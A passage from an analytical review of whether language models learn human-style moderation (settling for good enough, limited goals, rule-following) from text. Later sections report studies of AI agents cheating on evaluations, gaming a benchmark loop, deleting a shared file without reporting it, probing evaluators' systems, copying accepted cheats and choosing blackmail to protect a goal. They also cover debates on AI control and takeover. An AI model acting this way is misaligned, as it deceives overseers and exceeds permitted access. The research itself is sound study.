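The choices13k data fit this kind of comparison well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a program to search for formulas that predict those choices. The best formula distorts both payoffs and probabilities, then concentrates on the advantages each gamble has over the other. A somewhat simpler formula, a version of prospect theory, predicted the preferred gamble 82.4 percent of the time. Both formulas evaluate the two gambles and choose between them, and people shown only two gambles have no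 search to stop. Liu and colleagues' models may therefore have been wrong about what people maximize, not about whether they maximize.

The beauty contest has a similar ambiguity. A player who guesses 33 may have stopped thinking at the first answer that seemed good enough, or may have thought hard and concluded that the other players' guesses would average 50.

A direct test would need a record of people searching, such as the clicks that Caplin and colleagues collected from students adding up sums. Researchers could show a model everything a student had looked at so far and ask it whether the student kept searching. A model that expects people to maximize would predict more searching than the students actually did.

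Bargaining comes closer to this than gambling does. Like Simon's house seller, a player has to accept an offer or hold out for a better one, and loses something by waiting. Base models predicted these decisions better than their post-trained versions did in 75 of 79 comparisons. This suggests that models learn something from text about when people settle, and that post-training makes that knowledge harder to use. But Shapira and colleagues didn't examine whether the players had fixed thresholds, or whether the post-trained models overestimated how long players would hold out.

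*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares how long people and models stick with a goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as people, GPT-5 was more persistent, and most models differed from the human pattern. The test measured the models' own choices, so it doesn't show how the models expect people to choose.

Online shopping provides real searches that end in a purchase. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 shoppers and asked models to predict each shopper's next action. Models predicted poorly without special training and substantially better after training on shopping records. This again suggests that complete records teach models things about behavior that ordinary text does not.

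However, an overall score for predicting the next action is a poor measure of how well a model predicts stopping, because most actions are part of the search. In *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller dataset of 527 shopping sessions averaging 11 actions each, about 21 percent of clicks were on reviews and only 6.4 percent were purchases. A model that never predicted a purchase but got all the other clicks right would still be correct for about 94 percent of clicks.

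## Whether models themselves settle for good enough

A model that predicts shoppers badly might still shop much as they do, so the optimistic argument also depends on how models choose for themselves. Results so far are mixed. Models sometimes take the first option or produce only a third of what someone asked for, and sometimes continue well after they have enough.

### Taking the first offer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks what they sell, sometimes negotiates, and pays. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers can calculate how much each purchase benefits the customer. The shopping agents were all post-trained models, and they favored the first offers they received.

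A satisficer, like Simon's house seller, takes the first *acceptable* offer, whereas an agent with a position bias prefers whatever comes first. Suppose a customer needs an offer that scores at least 70, and three arrive in the order 55, 80, 90. A satisficer takes the 80, and an agent with a position bias takes the 55. If the first offer had scored 75, both would have taken it. To tell them apart, researchers could make the first offer steadily worse and see whether the agent starts to refuse it.

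Position bias is easier to recognize when all the options are visible at once. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro and colleagues had 175 people and five models play an alchemy game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur favored the first potion on the list, even though the potions were listed in random order. People and GPT-5 had no such preference, and Qwen3 32B leaned toward potions further down.

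Picking the first item on a short list saves no searching if the player has already read the whole list. So this looks like position bias in the models, and the people who played the same game didn't show it. The marketplace agents may well have the same bias, although an agent has a better reason to stop early when offers arrive one at a time than when it sees them in a list.

### Handing in less than someone asked for

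In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, both post-trained, for long answers. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and the DeepSeek model wrote 130. GPT-4o also listed five of the eight items requested in another prompt, and left out two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics.

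Ma and Liu then added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, but GPT-4o's list got slightly shorter. Ma and Liu raised the temperature at the same time, so the instruction may not explain all of the growth, though temperature alone seems unlikely to triple an essay's length.

GPT-4o could evidently write 988 words, so inability doesn't explain why it stopped at 326. But stopping there isn't quite satisficing either, because the request set the aspiration level at 1,000 words and the model fell far below it. This is closer to the lazy flat hunter who looks at two flats and takes the nicer. Post-training may also have given the model an aspiration level of its own, perhaps because raters liked short answers. Ma and Liu mention optimization for conciseness as a possible cause.

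They also looked for a subtler kind of settling, in which a model gives one answer while assigning a higher probability to a better one. They found little sign of this on a puzzle about when two trains meet. Their study used one puzzle and three long requests, so it is closer to a set of examples than to a measurement, and the models are old.

Users' complaints suggest the opposite. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and its largest category, at 43.4 percent, is overeagerness. But it lists no category for stopping too soon, and reporting bias affects what people write about AI too, since an agent that quits early is less interesting to post about than one that deletes someone's files.

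### Carrying on past enough

Some people expect language models to be safe from runaway maximization because they predict text instead of pursuing a goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this by putting post-trained models in simple simulations that last many steps. In some, the model has to keep one or more quantities near a target, as the body does with salt or temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. In others, it has to balance several objectives.

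The models drifted into maximizing quantities that should have stayed within bounds. The drift began at different times in different runs, but the models usually behaved in much the same way afterward. In a post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call the result strange because earlier discussions had mostly associated this problem with agents trained on rewards.

This is unusually direct evidence about limited goals, because the task specified how much was enough and the models went past it. The cause is less clear. Reward training may have left a general tendency to push numbers up, or a model that has just raised a quantity ten times may predict an eleventh increase because it continues the pattern. Running base models through the same simulations would help, since if they also exceeded the specified amount, that would point to prediction rather than reward training.

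The alchemy game shows that maximizing can be hard to tell from satisficing. People repeated their previous potion on 54 percent of turns, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often and also favored the easy two-ingredient potions more than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed successfully more often than people, but their scores dropped sharply in a surprise test on all the recipes. People's scores rose from 40 percent in the game to 64 percent in the test.

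Molinaro and colleagues compare the models' behavior to reward hacking, because repeating a known recipe succeeds steadily. The models may instead have found a potion that worked and stopped looking, as a satisficer would. If success is the measure, repeating the easiest recipe is also the best strategy, so satisficing and maximizing success lead to the same choices.

In this game, it was the people who didn't settle for good enough. They kept learning recipes they didn't need, for no extra pay and without knowing that a test was coming. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept going, learning nearly all of the recipes. When the researchers had it reason step by step, it repeated potions even less often than people did. Reasoning also somewhat reduced the drop in GPT-5's test score, so the models' narrowness may come partly from answering quickly.

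Gambling tasks show maximizing more clearly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five post-trained models with 360 people, 120 in each of three tasks. In one, players draw from four decks of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose money over time. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did. They also more consistently picked the option that had worked best so far, while people's choices were more random.

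In another task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players see how many boxes are each color, guess the color of the box with the coin, and stake a share of their points. People staked about 25 percent when the split was six to four and much more when it was lopsided. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 percent whatever the split.

If bets pay even money, each point staked at odds of six to four in the player's favor gains 0.2 points on average, so a player who maximizes expected points should stake as much as the rules allow. But a player who loses 90 percent of the pot has little left for the next round. If points carry over, the standard formula for the fastest long-run growth says to stake 20 percent at six to four and 80 percent at nine to one. People's bets look more like that, so cautious players could still be maximizing something other than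 expected points, such as long-run growth.

The models also differed in how much they staked. GPT-4o generally staked less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30 percent. Learning from human text didn't lead these models to risk similar amounts.

Models don't simply become more rational as they get larger. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to 12 models from four developers. In one pair of questions, the first gives you $1,000 and a choice between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. The second gives you $2,000 and a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both, but most people choose the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second.

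On six questions about preferences like these, more advanced and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, Claude 3 Haiku three and Claude 3 Opus four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update on new information, more advanced and larger models answered less like people and were correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

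Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They did not test this by comparing base models with post-trained ones. If they are right, post-training can add human traits as well as remove them. But the trait in this example is a willingness to gamble to avoid a loss, which is not really a form of moderation.

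### What rewards do to a stopping habit

The last premise of the optimistic argument is that what a model absorbs from text survives later training. A standard result about reward training gives some idea of when it should. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. With such a penalty, the best the model can do is to choose each act *a* with a probability proportional to

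*p*₀(*a*) × e^(*r*(*a*)/*β*)

where *p*₀ is the starting probability, *r* is the average reward for the act, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Rewards therefore multiply the odds, just as selective recording does in a corpus.

For example, a programming agent might receive a reward of 1 if its code passes a test and 0 otherwise, with *β* set to 0.1. At the start, it submits the first version that looks decent 90 percent of the time and keeps improving its code the other 10 percent. If both approaches pass equally often, their average rewards are equal and the agent still settles for the first decent version 90 percent of the time. If further work raises the chance of passing by 30 percentage points, the odds of continuing rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the agent settles early only 31 percent of the time.

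Now suppose the agent starts out cheating 1 percent of the time, cheating always passes, and honest work passes half the time. Training multiplies the odds of cheating by e⁵, or about 148, so the agent ends up cheating 60 percent of the time. These numbers are invented and describe an ideal outcome that real training only approaches, and developers can penalize cheating or fix the tests. Still, the example shows that it isn't enough to ask whether "moderation" survives, because a pass-or-fail reward can leave satisficing intact while making the agent cheat far more often.

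Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models are scarce. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one, with old models. Three models fine-tuned from Llama played economic games more rationally overall than the 13-billion-parameter Llama model itself, meaning closer to the textbook equilibrium. That equilibrium is to betray the other player in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and to keep your own money in a game about a shared fund. A higher rationality score can therefore mean less restraint, although an overall score doesn't show which games changed.

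Post-training can also improve a model's behavior, as it did for the model that Tice and colleagues trained on unfiltered text. Neither comparison measured when the model stopped searching.

A model that tends to settle for a good-enough answer can still be used in a process that keeps selecting for better ones. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three leading models wrote fast programs for graphics chips. A loop kept each new program only if it beat the best one so far, then prompted the model for another. Of 53 programs that won in the measured settings, 16 lost their advantage in settings the loop hadn't measured. Some checked which setting they were running in, ran very fast in the measured one, and were slow or wrong in the others. Gallego had not prompted the models to cheat, and classed some of the failures as overfitting or benign. No score was high enough to make the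 loop stop, so it would have kept selecting for such tricks whatever the models' own habits were.

### What cheating rates show about text

Researchers have measured rule-following in current models much more thoroughly than stopping. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table also draws on InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

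| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Developers all draw heavily on the public web, so differences in human-written text probably don't explain most of that gap. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Post-training is the more plausible cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, and it concludes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that training techniques, including alignment training, have a substantial influence.

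But every agent in the table learned from text what a rule is and what a shortcut is, so that learning can't explain why the agents differ, however much it contributes to what they have in common. OpenAI's low rates could mean that post-training preserved a restraint the model had learned from human writing, or that post-training created it. Google's high rates could come from rewards that favored cheating, or from the corner-cutting that people write about. Developers also don't publish the data mixtures they use late in training, which may differ much more than their web text does. Testing a base model wouldn't easily settle the question, because it doesn't reliably carry out an agent's tasks.

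The results show that what models inherit from text isn't enough to guarantee honest work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat. In one case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. Simon expected a chooser's aspiration level to fall when it found nothing satisfactory, but this model kept its goal and widened its search to places it had no permission to look.

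Instructions can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent with no warning to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under those strictest instructions. In four models, a warning increased cheating.

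Other agents' behavior can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

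A text predictor's output depends on its context, so it isn't surprising that whether an agent built from one follows the rules depends on which other agents it works with. A single cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and the 0.8 percent figure might not hold for a model that works beside less honest ones.

A low rate of misconduct may not reflect restraint. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate into the chance that a model reaches a decision and the chance that the decision, once reached, is harmful. If only 10 of 100 runs reach a decision and 6 of those 10 end in blackmail, the blackmail rate is 6 percent, even though the model chose blackmail in most of the runs where it made a decision. In their simulated office, the low rates for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,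 a post-trained model, came mostly from runs that never reached a decision.

### Where human restraint comes from

If people's restraint depends on something that text doesn't contain, a model could copy the restrained behavior without acquiring what sustains it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives such an account in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He expects future AIs to seek power ruthlessly, and thinks that people who share his view should explain why humans mostly don't.

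His explanation is a social drive he calls Approval Reward. When someone you're dealing with pays attention to you and seems pleased, your brain treats this as rewarding, and when they seem upset it feels bad. The same happens when you only imagine what they would think. People therefore take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. They also enjoy the early steps of a long plan, such as saving for a car, because they can picture their friends' approval long before they have the car.

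Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would have the same effect on a machine. He expects that if you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following a rule, the robot will want to be noticed following rules, and will deceive you when that works better. Human approval differs because the brain's reward system responds to a person's own thoughts and plans as well as to their visible behavior. He adds that nobody knows how to build this into an AI, and that developers might not do it even if they could.

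Language models are an awkward case for this theory. Byrnes agrees that learning by imitating people gives them some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces. Optimists find that encouraging, while pessimists reply that the behavior is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

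Vaid's experiments are relevant to this dispute, although they had a different purpose. Someone who cares about approval might well copy a cheat that the group had accepted, but a rejection should discourage them. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. That looks more like continuing a pattern than wanting approval. But an agent might also treat a rejected cheat as a hint about what is possible, so the result doesn't rule out some concern for approval.

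Models may also learn the wrong lessons from text. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a model that blackmails someone is generalizing from what people do when one side has far more power or information than the other. A model can thus learn from a corpus both the restraint people show among equals and what they do when nobody can stop them.

Even if Byrnes is right about people, his theory mainly concerns following rules. He lists status-seeking among the effects of Approval Reward, and a person can win a lot of approval by never settling for good enough. The theory would not explain why shoppers buy the first decent kettle they find, since doing so is unlikely to win them admiration.

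### Whether safe motives have to be human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motives have to be very human. He explains why in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, which would be catastrophic in a powerful system.

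Carlsmith grants that this would be disastrous for an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, because a powerful enough AI with slightly wrong goals would produce terrible results. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue. Such a refusal applies to actions, whatever their results, and only has to work in the dangerous situations an AI actually meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are often reliable enough to use.

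Carlsmith describes an AI's incentives with four quantities. Satisfaction is how happy it is with its best non-rogue option, and ambition is how much it wants the power it could gain. Inhibition is how averse it is to going rogue, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of trying and failing. The first three correspond roughly to the three kinds of moderation. An AI with high satisfaction stops at good enough, one with low ambition has limited goals, and one with strong inhibition keeps within rules. Carlsmith relies heavily on inhibition, so on his view a model could be safe without inheriting people's tendency to settle.

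Text still matters to Carlsmith's argument because a language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and harm, which makes it more likely that later training can build motives around those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Carlsmith accepts that a model may know what honesty is without being honest, but he takes some comfort from how well fairly simple methods have worked so far. He also complains that pessimists count bad behavior as evidence for their view without counting good behavior against it.

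Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI which accepts correction is a better target for now than one with perfect values, but they expect the attempt to fail because taking control would help an AI with almost any goal. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that badly wants some outcome, and has a rule against the obvious way to get it, may look for the nearest method the rule doesn't cover. Something like this happened in the hacking exercises, where warnings against cheating led the model to switch from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own systems.

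Jaipersaud and Creager give another reason for doubt. They asked their Qwen model to choose between losing a goal and doing some harm to save it, and they varied the goal and the harm. The model was more inclined to do harm when it rated the goal as more important, and less inclined when it rated the harm as more severe. Adding these two ratings explained over half of the variation in its choices, even for combinations they had held back. A firm inhibition would not weaken as the goal became more important. The study tested one older model on short written dilemmas, and developers might train much firmer refusals into newer models.

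Carlsmith also admits that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations than human ones. He thinks AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives might turn down power, but that relying on them to do so would be extremely dangerous. If developers have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement, with the AIs' help.
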